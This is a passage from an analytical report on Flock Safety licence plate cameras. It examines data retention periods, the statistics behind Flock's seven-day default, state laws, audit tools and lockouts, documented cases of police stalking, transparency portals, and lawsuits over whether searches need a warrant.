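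A more plausible worry is that Evidence Mode keeps every result a search returns. If it does, the Elk Grove operator who went through 6,000 results to find one car would have preserved 5,999 pictures unrelated to the case.

Langley's version is probably what Flock means, since his post is more detailed and Fortune's report is compatible with it. But he doesn't say by what date Flock deletes preserved reads, whether a department can preserve reads from another department's cameras, or who can search preserved reads. A city considering a switch to seven days should get those answers in writing.

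### Ninety per cent of which searches?

Flock justifies the shorter period with a statistic that appears in two versions. Langley wrote that "over 90% of searches without a full plate" happen within a week. In the statement the ACLU quotes, the figure is "roughly 90 percent of all searches", and WHMI also reported this broader version. The ACLU takes "within a week" to mean within a week of the camera recording the data.

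Langley's narrower figure covers only searches by description or partial plate. Officers usually run these soon after a crime, when a witness remembers a grey Nissan but not its plate number. The figure leaves out searches for a complete plate, in which the officer already knows the car and may want its history. Full-plate searches benefit most from 30 days of records and reveal the most about a driver, so the figure is weak evidence that police can do without older records.

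Under the broader version, Flock would be conceding much more. With 30-day retention, reads more than a week old make up 23/30 of the database, or about 77%. Flock would have been storing about 15 billion records at any one time for about a tenth of its searches. The ACLU points out that Flock had never admitted this before.

Both versions can be true only if searches for complete plates also mostly concern the past week. For example, if half of all searches used a complete plate, and 60% of those and 90% of the rest concerned the past week, the overall figure would be 75%. Flock could resolve this by publishing separate figures for the two kinds of search.

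Neither version measures how important the older searches are. Phoenix police averaged about 70 Flock searches a day, so a tenth would be about seven, and some of those might concern murders. The statistic also excludes searches that officers would have run on day 40 if the records had still existed.

### The argument for keeping records longer

The best argument for a longer period is that police often don't hear about a crime within a week. If someone burgles a house on the second day of a family's two-week holiday, seven-day retention would delete the read of the burglar's plate about five days before the family came home and called the police. A detective couldn't then use Evidence Mode, which can preserve only reads that haven't been deleted.

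Older reads can also add to an existing case. In the Brown University investigation, one clear picture from the last few days could have given police the plate, but the earlier passes showed how long the car had been in the area, which might help prove planning.

Deleting records can also hurt innocent people. The woman in Los Angeles who spent 13 days in jail because she drove a black Dodge Durango might have wanted plate reads showing that her car was somewhere else. Under seven-day retention, those reads would have been deleted while she was in jail unless someone had preserved them. Langley describes Evidence Mode as a tool for detectives rather than defence lawyers.

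Until August, Flock itself argued for keeping records for 30 days. In its January policy, it wrote that this period strongly protected privacy while providing enough evidence "in the majority of cases".

The ACLU recommends keeping records for 48 hours. It says seven days could be a "step in the right direction", but objects that governments can get a longer period just by asking. This slightly overstates how easily they can go beyond 30 days, because Flock's January policy requires approval for that. The ACLU also argues more broadly that Flock can't put all the responsibility on its customers, because it built the system that lets them store months of records of people's movements.

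EFF's *Too little too late Flock admits their technology needs reforms* (2026) calls the new default the most consequential of the August changes. EFF expects towns can easily switch back to longer periods, but notes that Flock has sometimes charged for them and that some cities won't want to pay. Customers who choose seven days also get Evidence Mode free, which gives them another reason to keep records for less time.

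EFF mainly objects that nothing stops Flock from reversing the change if police customers start leaving for a competitor. EFF wants legislators to set the limits and police to get a warrant before searching a vehicle's past movements, however short the retention period.

Flock has published only the timing of searches, so it is hard to estimate how many cases would go unsolved under a seven-day limit. A more useful figure would be the number of solved cases that depended on a plate read between eight and 30 days old. Flock claims to help solve more than a million crimes a year, so it should be able to check a sample of them.

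### Legal limits

Legislators have proposed or adopted very different retention periods. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports the strictest proposal, from Wyoming, and a new order from Missouri's governor giving police 30 days to delete records not tied to an active investigation. The table compares these periods with the others, using the example of the commuter who passes four plate readers a day.

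| Longest period | Source | Status | Records of the commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Wyoming draft bill | Proposed | Usually none |
| 48 hours | ACLU | Recommendation | 8 |
| 7 days | Flock, for new police customers | Default | 28 |
| 21 days | Washington State | Law | 84 |
| 30 days | Missouri | Governor's order | 120 |
| 1 year | Flock, with elected approval | Company policy | 1,460 |

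The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah may put new limits on surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a proposed package of bills that would require faster deletion in Utah.

#### Washington's 21 days

Washington had no law on plate readers until 30 March 2026, although at least 23 other states had regulated them since 2007, according to a Seattle Times story carried by Government Technology. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), public agencies must delete plate reads within 21 days, with these exceptions:

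- Police can keep a read for as long as they need it as evidence of an offence that the law lets them investigate with plate readers.
- An agency can keep reads under a warrant, subpoena or court order until the case ends.
- Parking authorities have until 12 hours after a parking case is finally settled.
- Traffic researchers have 30 days.
- Agencies that enforce rules on commercial vehicles, for example at weigh stations, have six months.

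Anyone who deliberately keeps data in violation of the law commits a gross misdemeanour, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The 21-day limit is therefore much firmer than a default, which Flock can change by announcing it in a blog post. Flock says it has applied the limit to all its agency customers in the state, so Monroe's retention period fell from 30 days to 21 halfway through a two-year contract.

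The American Immigration Council and IRIS report that advocates, including the ACLU of Washington, called the period a compromise that was only marginally shorter than before. That description is fair, because the commuter's 120 records fall to 84, which still cover three Tuesdays.

The law's definition of a plate reader system includes software that turns pictures of plates into data, whether the camera is fixed or mobile. A police drone running Inflight LPR seems to qualify, so in Washington its plate reads should also be deleted after 21 days.

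The limit doesn't apply to private customers, because it covers only data collected "by or on behalf of an agency". A hardware store in Monroe can keep its plate reads longer than the police can. Under the law, police may obtain privately held reads only with a warrant based on probable cause. But Flock argues that the law might not, and perhaps cannot, stop a business from volunteering them.

Flock may be right that the shop would break no rule, but the restriction applies to the agency, and the words "may obtain" seem to cover accepting data as a gift. If Flock's interpretation prevailed, police could get 30-day-old reads from a shop's car park after their own had been deleted.

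#### Wyoming's three minutes

A Wyoming House bill on plate readers died in February 2026 when members did not consider it for introduction, according to the Wyoming Legislature (2026). Republican Representative Daniel Singh presented a new draft to a select committee in July, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Groundbreaking Bill Would Give Wyoming Residents Property Rights Over Their Data* (2026).

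By autumn, the draft barred cameras from capturing anything except the plate. Police would have to delete each record within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an active investigation or the system detected a violation of the law. Chris Rothfuss, a Democratic state senator, told fellow lawmakers that the aim was to prevent "casual access" to systems that can track vehicles. The committee is now sponsoring a bill, according to *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras* (Hall, 2 December 2026). The full legislature has not voted on it and could still change the three-minute limit.

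Three minutes is long enough to compare a plate with a hotlist and send an alert, so police could still catch a stolen car as it passed. But at Flock's national average of 5,500 reads a day, a camera would hold about 11 reads at a time instead of 165,000, so nobody could look up where a car was yesterday. Without pictures of the vehicle, officers also couldn't search for a grey Nissan or check that an alert was for the right make of car.

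The proposal would therefore limit plate readers to their earlier use, alerting police to wanted cars. That is close to the ideal rule for someone who accepts hotlists but objects to keeping records of everyone else. But it would hinder investigations like the one at Brown, where police had no plate to put on a hotlist when the car drove past.

### What automatic deletion does not reach

Flock's deletion schedule applies only to the copy in Flock's system. Suppose a camera in a town with seven-day retention photographs a car on 1 March. On 3 March a detective from the next town finds the image through one-to-one sharing and saves it to a burglary file. On 8 March the system deletes the original, but the detective's copy remains, and the first town has no technical way to remove it.

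Flock expects its customers to save such copies. The Monroe contract makes the city responsible for downloading footage and archiving it on its own storage devices. Flock also runs an Evidence Validator, which lets an agency upload a saved plate image after the retention period and have it authenticated for use in court. It works for files downloaded after 1 July 2025.

Each agency's own rules determine how long it keeps saved copies. In Raleigh, North Carolina, plate reads are deleted after 30 days unless police have preserved them for a specific criminal investigation, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* Preserved reads can be kept for years, which is reasonable for evidence in a murder trial but less so for a list of cars that turned out to be irrelevant. Washington's law partly addresses this by requiring agencies to delete data they kept under a court order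 once the case is over.

If a police department deletes its own plate reads after seven days, its officers can presumably still search older reads shared by a neighbour that keeps them for 30 days.

Flock can also keep records from being deleted. The good-faith clause in the Monroe contract lets it "preserve" footage as well as disclose it. In a customer guide posted on HaveIBeenFlocked, Flock Safety says it often starts preserving data within hours of a request. The deletion schedule also doesn't cover images that Flock has already anonymised to train its software.

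Washington requires agencies to keep audit logs for two years, about 35 times as long as the plate reads. The longer period is useful because a stalking victim may not suspect an officer until months later. But the logs also record what officers typed, including plate numbers. The law therefore bans police from using these entries for investigations and requires agencies to partly redact plate numbers before releasing a log to the public.

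Flock says its plate readers automatically delete images from the camera after uploading them. But the camera whose software hackers extracted in 2026 reportedly still held 1.6 million images, which is 24 to 48 days' worth at Flock's average traffic and six to 12 images per vehicle. If those were ordinary plate reads, that camera was not deleting them as Flock describes, and a city that cut its retention period to seven days could still have older images stored on its cameras.

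## Search rules, audits and warrants

Officers don't need a judge's permission to look up where a car has been. They "just type a plate number and go", according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Flock sets some of the controls on these searches, and the officer's department sets the rest. The table lists the controls in the order an officer encounters them.

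| Control | Who sets it | Was it optional? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Department | The department chooses who gets one | Unchanged |
| Multi-factor login | Flock | Yes | Required since early August 2026 |
| Stated reason | Flock requires it, the officer writes it | No | Required |
| Offence type | Flock in California, department elsewhere | Yes, outside California | Required in California since December 2025 |
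| Case code | Department, then Flock | Yes, since July 2025 | Required for police by the end of 2026, except in emergencies |
| Blocked terms | Flock in some states, department elsewhere | Yes, in most states | Unchanged |
| Audit log | Flock | No | Automatic |
| Audit Assistance | Department, then Flock | Yes, since April 2026 | Required for police by the end of 2026 |
| Automatic lockout | Flock | New | Due by 1 January 2027 |
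| Transparency portal | Department | Yes | Still optional |

Flock announced the new requirements in August but gave police until the end of the year to adopt case codes and Audit Assistance, so a department could still be using neither in early December.

### Logging in

Multi-factor login should make it much harder for officers to use a colleague's account, since it often requires a code sent to the colleague's phone. One Indianapolis officer faces criminal charges for allegedly using another officer's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026).

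Former officers can keep searching Flock data if nobody closes their accounts. *Cops left the force. They kept tracking people* (MacMillan, Harwell and Schaffer, 2026) describes an investigator who left a Georgia sheriff's office in 2021. He handed in his gun and badge but kept his Flock login, and he searched more than 60 times over the next five years. He repeatedly looked up a personalised plate bearing his wife's middle name. Police arrested him in July 2026, after a tip, and charged him with stalking her. The sheriff's office had not regularly checked who had access.

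MacMillan and colleagues report that officials have discovered at least 11 cases of unauthorised people searching Flock. A former officer who still has an active account and his own phone would probably pass a multi-factor check, so departments need to close accounts when people leave. Flock could help by requiring departments to confirm their user lists every few months.

### Giving a reason

Flock's software requires a reason for every search, but it has accepted almost anything as one. The Institute for Justice (IJ) obtained search records from Norfolk, Virginia, in a lawsuit against the city. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

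In Joplin, Missouri, a local activist group told The Washington Post that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. A one-word reason such as "stolen" can be legitimate, but an auditor can't check it without knowing which theft the officer was investigating.

The offence type replaces some of this free text with a menu. Officers choose from a list of crimes, so they can't enter text such as "la la la la" there. This makes the logs easier to sort and count, but not necessarily more accurate. The ACLU objects that the menu gives officers a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, whether or not their choice is true.

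Flock Safety says its software doesn't query a California agency's cameras if a search contains a blocked word. But the ACLU says officers quickly learned to get past such filters by typing "investigation" or "hehehe".

#### Case codes

The case code is more promising because an auditor can compare it with records outside Flock. Fortune reports that officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system that ties the search to a specific case. They can skip the code in an emergency, but Langley says the system will flag every such search for an administrator to review.

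In early August, ACLU analyst Jay Stanley told The Washington Post that a case number should be "standard expected practice" because it could make lying harder to do and easier to detect in a department "well-managed enough to care". But after Flock agreed to require one, the ACLU asked why an ineffective voluntary measure would work better once it was mandatory.

Requiring a case number for a search does little by itself, because an officer can copy one from any open file. The number becomes useful when someone checks the file and finds that the car has nothing to do with the case. Flock can require the number, but so far it has left checking the files to the departments.

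### Logs, flags and lockouts

Flock has always kept an audit log of every plate reader search, but until 2026 someone at the department had to go through the log to find problems. Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), a company announcement, describes earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive".

Audit Assistance, which Flock launched in April 2026 at no extra charge, continuously monitors searches and flags those that don't fit the department's usual pattern, such as repeated searches for the same vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. The administrator then decides whether to investigate.

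At first, most departments left it off. A Flock spokesman told The Washington Post that roughly one in four had turned it on. On 13 August, less than two weeks after the newspaper published its investigation, Langley put the figure at more than a third. More departments may have turned it on after the story, or the spokesman and Langley may have counted different groups of customers.

The tool has found misuse. Flock says that police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it flagged signs of misconduct. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) confirms that an internal audit of the Flock system led to the case. The department asked for an investigation on 25 June, which led to the arrest of all five on 6 July. In August, police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, four of them officers. The department told Fortune that it had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function.

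Comparing searches with a department's usual pattern could miss personal searches where many officers run them, because they would look normal. An officer dismissed in Niceville, Florida, told The Washington Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His former chief replied that an audit had found only one offender.

The flags also go to people inside the department. In Braselton, Georgia, the officer who was stalking a former girlfriend was the police chief. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, after a separate inquiry found that the detective had misused it too. Flock could send copies of serious flags to someone outside the police, such as a city auditor.

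The automatic lockout will suspend an officer's account when their searches meet Flock's criteria for abnormal behaviour, until an administrator reviews it. This could stop a stalker within a few nights, before they have run several hundred searches. But a detective who checks a murder suspect's car every hour through the night may produce a similar search pattern, so a threshold low enough to catch every stalker will also lock out honest detectives.

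### How much misuse is there?

Published counts differ mainly because they measure different things:

| Count | What it covers | How the compilers made it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 officers | Unauthorised use of any maker's plate readers | The Washington Post analysed police and court records, August 2026 |
| 28 cases | Stalking of romantic partners | Early version of the Institute for Justice list, from media reports since 2024 |
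| About 90 cases | Stalking of romantic interests | Later version of the same list, from media reports and public records |
| 197 incidents | All misuse, plus wrongful stops and other errors | Institute for Justice database, including cases up to September 2026 |

The authorities had charged or accused all 50 officers the Post identified. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock. In 26 of the 50 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The Post drew partly on local news reports and on cases the Institute for Justice had already compiled, so the counts overlap.

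The list of police stalking cases more than tripled within months. Some of the added cases go back years, so much of the growth must come from more people looking for cases, and stalking by officers probably didn't triple.

#### Found by an audit: Sumter County, Florida

In July 2026 an internal audit at the Sumter County sheriff's office found irregular activity by a detective who had worked there since 2019. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Sumter County sheriff's detective fired, arrested over alleged database misuse*, she had allegedly looked up her husband's ex-wife in Flock, as well as in a court records system and Florida's driver and vehicle database.

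Investigators say she entered case numbers from unrelated investigations and created false electronic records to make the searches look legitimate. The office suspended her immediately after interviewing her, then fired and arrested her.

Requiring a case code would not have stopped these searches, because she allegedly supplied codes. But the audit caught the searches, which is a good reason to think auditing matters more than the form an officer fills in.

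#### Found by a tip: Albany County, New York

A senior investigator at the Albany County sheriff's office allegedly ran more than 4,000 searches without a legitimate police purpose. About 3,000 were for her ex-girlfriend's car, according to WSHU's *Albany County Sheriff's investigator searched Flock cameras for ex's car 3,000 times* (2026). She searched for four other plates hundreds of times each, WPXI reports.

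The Institute for Justice dates the case to December 2024. If the searches began then and continued until her arrest on 9 September 2026, she averaged between four and five searches a day for the ex-girlfriend's car. An outside source tipped off the sheriff, who investigated with Flock's help. Prosecutors charged her with official misconduct and falsifying business records, both misdemeanours.

Audit Assistance should flag thousands of searches for one plate. Public accounts don't show whether the office had turned it on. If it had, either the software failed to flag the searches or nobody acted on the flags.

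WSB-TV's *Affidavit* reports that an officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car 717 times over 21 months, or slightly more than once a day. Police arrested him in August 2026.

#### How cases come to light

The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the stalking cases. Most emerged after victims complained to the police, usually about stalking in general. Many victims did not know that plate readers were involved.

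Its later entries credit audits somewhat more often. Six of them cite an internal audit as the source of the discovery. With the cases in Sumter County, Savannah and Mooresville, North Carolina, the total is at least 11 cases out of about 90. In five others, journalists exposed the officer, sometimes by spotting odd patterns in public search logs. Two victims in other cases found the searches themselves by entering their plate numbers on HaveIBeenFlocked.

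Routine audits can catch improper searches even when there are fairly few of them. Mooresville police audit their Flock searches every month, and Law&Crime reports that they found an officer who had allegedly looked up her boyfriend's ex-wife 31 times and made up reasons for the searches.

Random checks would also catch many long-running cases. If a department compared a random 1% of its searches with the case files, an officer's 717 improper searches would put about seven in the sample, and the chance that none appeared would be less than one in a thousand (0.99⁷¹⁷). An officer with 31 improper searches would escape the sample about 73% of the time. For Norfolk, with 230,000 searches in two years, checking 1% would mean reviewing about three files a day, a small workload for such a powerful system.

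#### Why nobody knows the true rate

Flock says that officers who misuse its system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The Post's 46 Flock cases come to about one user in 3,000, but they include only users who were caught and publicly accused over several years, not everyone who misused the system.

The ACLU points out that Flock and its tools might be catching 95% of violators or 5%. If they catch 95%, the 46 known cases would mean there are about 48 offenders in total. If they catch 5%, there would be 920, or roughly one user in 150.

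Detection of misuse varies from place to place. Georgia has about 3% of the US population but 21 of the roughly 90 cases on the stalking list. Misusing plate reader data is a specific crime in Georgia, state investigators pursue it, and Flock has sold cameras there since the company started. These factors are a more likely explanation for the high count than worse conduct by Georgia officers.

Departments that examine their logs sometimes find that several officers misused the system. DeKalb County, also in Georgia, suspended eight officers in August 2026, according to the Institute for Justice. This suggests that much misuse remains undiscovered elsewhere, though departments that look and find nothing rarely make the news. An independent audit of a random sample of departments would give a much better estimate of how common misuse is than a list of scandals.

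### What the public portals show

A resident checking on the local police can start with the department's transparency portal, if it has one. Langley said in August that more than 1,500 agencies had published one. That is roughly 30% of Flock's police customers, which number about 5,000.

In November 2026 the Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, published a study of 1,517 agencies' portals. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, also used a volunteer map to examine where the cameras are. The portals were good on the basics:

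| Information | Share of the 1,517 agencies that gave it |
|---|---|
| Number of cameras | Over 90% |
| Searches per month | Over 90% |
| Retention period | Over 90% |
| Sharing with other groups | 66% |
| Any data about individual searches | Half |

A monthly search total is of little use for finding misuse. If a city reports 3,000 searches in a month, a resident can't tell whether they were all for stolen cars or included an officer looking up his wife every day. Data about individual searches could reveal such a pattern, but only about 760 agencies, or 15% of Flock's police customers, publish any.

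A department also writes its own portal. A statement there that officers may not use the system for personal reasons describes the policy but doesn't show whether anyone enforces it. After Auburn and Ithaca, New York, voted to cut ties with Flock, *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026) noted that questions remained about data sharing, retention and investigative results, and about who would oversee any replacement.

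The ACLU of Rhode Island says even existing portals can be hard to find. It disputes a Flock representative's claim to a town council that Flock is the "most transparent law enforcement tool in the country". Flock could easily resolve part of this dispute by publishing a complete list of portals and making portals compulsory, as it is doing with Audit Assistance.

### Flock's case for its tools

Flock mainly argues that its logs make misuse unusually easy to prove. An officer who follows his former wife in a patrol car may leave no record, but Flock stores every search he makes for her. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, told The Washington Post that the known cases were "truly a nonissue". He said that more than 40 officers had faced discipline, charges or dismissal who would not have without Flock.

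Prosecutors can get exact dates and numbers from the logs. Officers misused police databases long before Flock existed, and Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Fortune that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches".

But Ulevitch leaves out that Flock gave these officers a way to follow people across a region without leaving their desks. The logs also did not always help in time. In the Braselton case, the police chief looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. The Washington Post reports that he told the woman in July 2024 that he had used a Flock camera, and claimed it was a single lapse.

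When she asked for a restraining order in August 2025, a judge refused because she couldn't prove the stalking was continuing. The evidence was in the search logs, which she couldn't get. State agents arrested the chief three months later, and he died before a trial. Langley cited what appears to be this case in an April 2026 talk as evidence that the safeguards worked. The safeguards gave investigators evidence but failed to protect her for more than a year.

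Langley has also argued that misuse is inevitable and that departments, not Flock, should discipline officers. "No one elected me the police chief of America," he told Forbes in 2025. His August changes partly reverse that position, since Flock will now lock out officers whose own departments might not have disciplined them.

Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at EFF, responds that Flock already claimed to have guardrails while the abuses were happening. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation of Audit Assistance, because a rise in the number of officers caught doesn't show how many the tool missed. The request is fair, and Flock could meet it by giving outside researchers old logs that contain known cases of stalking, then publishing how many of those cases the tool flags and how many false alarms it raises.

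#### Searches that a department approves

Most of the new controls are meant to detect officers acting on their own, and would do little about a search that an officer's superiors want. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) analysed 10 months of nationwide searches and found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests.

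Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes at a protest, such as an assault. But an officer told to identify people who attended a peaceful march could search during normal hours, use a real case code and look up each car only once. Audit Assistance would be unlikely to flag those searches. To prevent them, a city or state has to forbid them, and someone outside the police has to read the logs.

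### Do police need a warrant?

The Institute for Justice thinks none of these controls addresses the main problem. Robert Frommer, one of its lawyers, told Fortune that the August changes were "window dressing" because police officers still decide whom to search for and when, and he wants judges to make those decisions instead.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct one. Courts have long held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy, so an officer can write down a passing plate without a warrant. The dispute is whether this still holds when hundreds of cameras record every plate and an officer can look up weeks of records.

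#### Norfolk

In June 2024 a judge in Norfolk's state trial court ruled that collecting location data from the city's 172 Flock cameras was a search, and that prosecutors could not use data collected without a warrant as evidence in a criminal case. She compared the database to a GPS tracker on a car. The US Supreme Court had treated the use of such a tracker as a search in *United States v. Jones* (2012).

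The ruling drew national attention, but one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. In October 2025, Virginia's Court of Appeals allowed Flock evidence that a trial judge had excluded in another Norfolk case, *Commonwealth v. Church*.

In October 2024 the Institute for Justice sued in federal court on behalf of two Norfolk residents who objected to the city recording their movements. Michael Soyfer, one of their lawyers, argues that the system puts information about people's movements over time "in the hands of every officer", and that without warrants, abuse is predictable.

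Norfolk argues that a plate reader photographs a car at one point on a public road and doesn't follow it. In January 2026 the federal trial judge ruled for the city, finding that its cameras did not capture enough of residents' movements to amount to a search. The residents' lawyers continued the case, and the Institute for Justice still described it as active in September.

#### San Jose

San Jose, California, faces both federal and state lawsuits. The Institute for Justice brought the federal suit on the same Fourth Amendment grounds as in Norfolk, and it was still representing San Jose residents in September 2026. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California filed the state suit in November 2025 for two community groups. They argue that searching the city's stored plate reads without a warrant violates California's constitution, which has its own privacy protections. A victory on that ground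 could change police practice in California even if federal courts keep siding with cities.

#### What *Chatrie* may change

A newer Supreme Court decision, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), may help the residents. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino that the court held that police access to someone's precise location history is a search that requires a warrant, regardless of scope. He argues that the same reasoning could cover large plate reader networks.

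If police need a warrant for even a short period of location history, the gaps between Norfolk's cameras matter less. Four plate readers on a commuter's daily route record her location far less often than her phone does, but their records may still show where she works.

Cities can reply that a plate reader records only what anyone standing at the roadside could see, while a phone can reveal where someone is inside a private building. That is probably their best argument, but it is hard to predict how judges will weigh it.

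#### The practical objection

Police also object that warrants take time. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises departments and technology vendors, told The Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly, and that a warrant could delay their response to an active threat.

The objection is strong for a kidnapping but weaker for a month-old burglary. US law already lets police act without a warrant in many emergencies. A warrant rule could also exempt hotlist alerts and cover only searches of stored license plate reads.

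A bigger difficulty with requiring warrants is the number of searches. Norfolk's officers ran 230,000 in two years, or about 315 a day, far more than judges could review. Police would have to give up most of them. Supporters of a warrant rule would count that as a benefit, since it would deter officers from searching for personal reasons, such as looking up a former girlfriend. But police would also lose some quick, legitimate checks that solve ordinary thefts.

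A Flock spokesman told the Post that the company isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant". Flock can't decide what the Constitution requires, but it could add a compulsory field for a warrant number, as it is doing for case codes.

### What the law requires

No federal law governs how police use plate readers, and state laws vary. Thirteen states require police to audit officers' use of the readers, according to researchers at New York University's Policing Project, whose findings The Washington Post reported in August 2026. At least eight make misuse a crime. Georgia classes it as a misdemeanour "of a high and aggravated nature".

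Officers who misuse plate reader data can avoid prosecution if no law specifically makes it a crime. In San Jose, police said an officer had looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she was. Lartey reports that the department fired the officer but he did not face criminal charges, partly because California's laws on unauthorised searches don't cover plate reader data.

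Idaho has a similar gap. After a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general about a sheriff there, the sheriff looked up his wife's car several times a day over the following weeks, according to The Washington Post. He said he was testing the system's reliability. The attorney general concluded that his office couldn't prove a crime and is now working with legislators on a law against such searches.

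Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, set statewide rules by executive order on 30 September 2026. Officers must state a "legitimate purpose" for each search, and agencies must audit searches every month. The audits are the stronger safeguard, because officers elsewhere have made up purposes for their searches. Kehoe, a Republican who supports the cameras, wants legislators to turn the rules into law, with "very serious consequences" for people who break them.

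In Pennsylvania, a bipartisan group of legislators has proposed rules on audit trails and reasons for searches. Watford reports that the proposal would also let people harmed by misuse sue. Victims could then seek a remedy without relying on the offender's own department or a local prosecutor.

#### The Ban Flock Act

The best-known federal proposal does less than its name suggests. Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act in October 2026. It applies to plate readers in general and would not explicitly ban Flock or its products. It would:

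- prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers
- block federal funding for state and local governments' use of them
- let people sue if federal use of plate readers violates their rights

This bill would not ban plate readers, although Seets describes the proposals in Congress as ranging from tighter regulation to potentially banning them "outright". A city that pays for its Flock cameras with local taxes could keep them and continue to search its plate reads without a warrant, and the bill would not require it to audit its searches.
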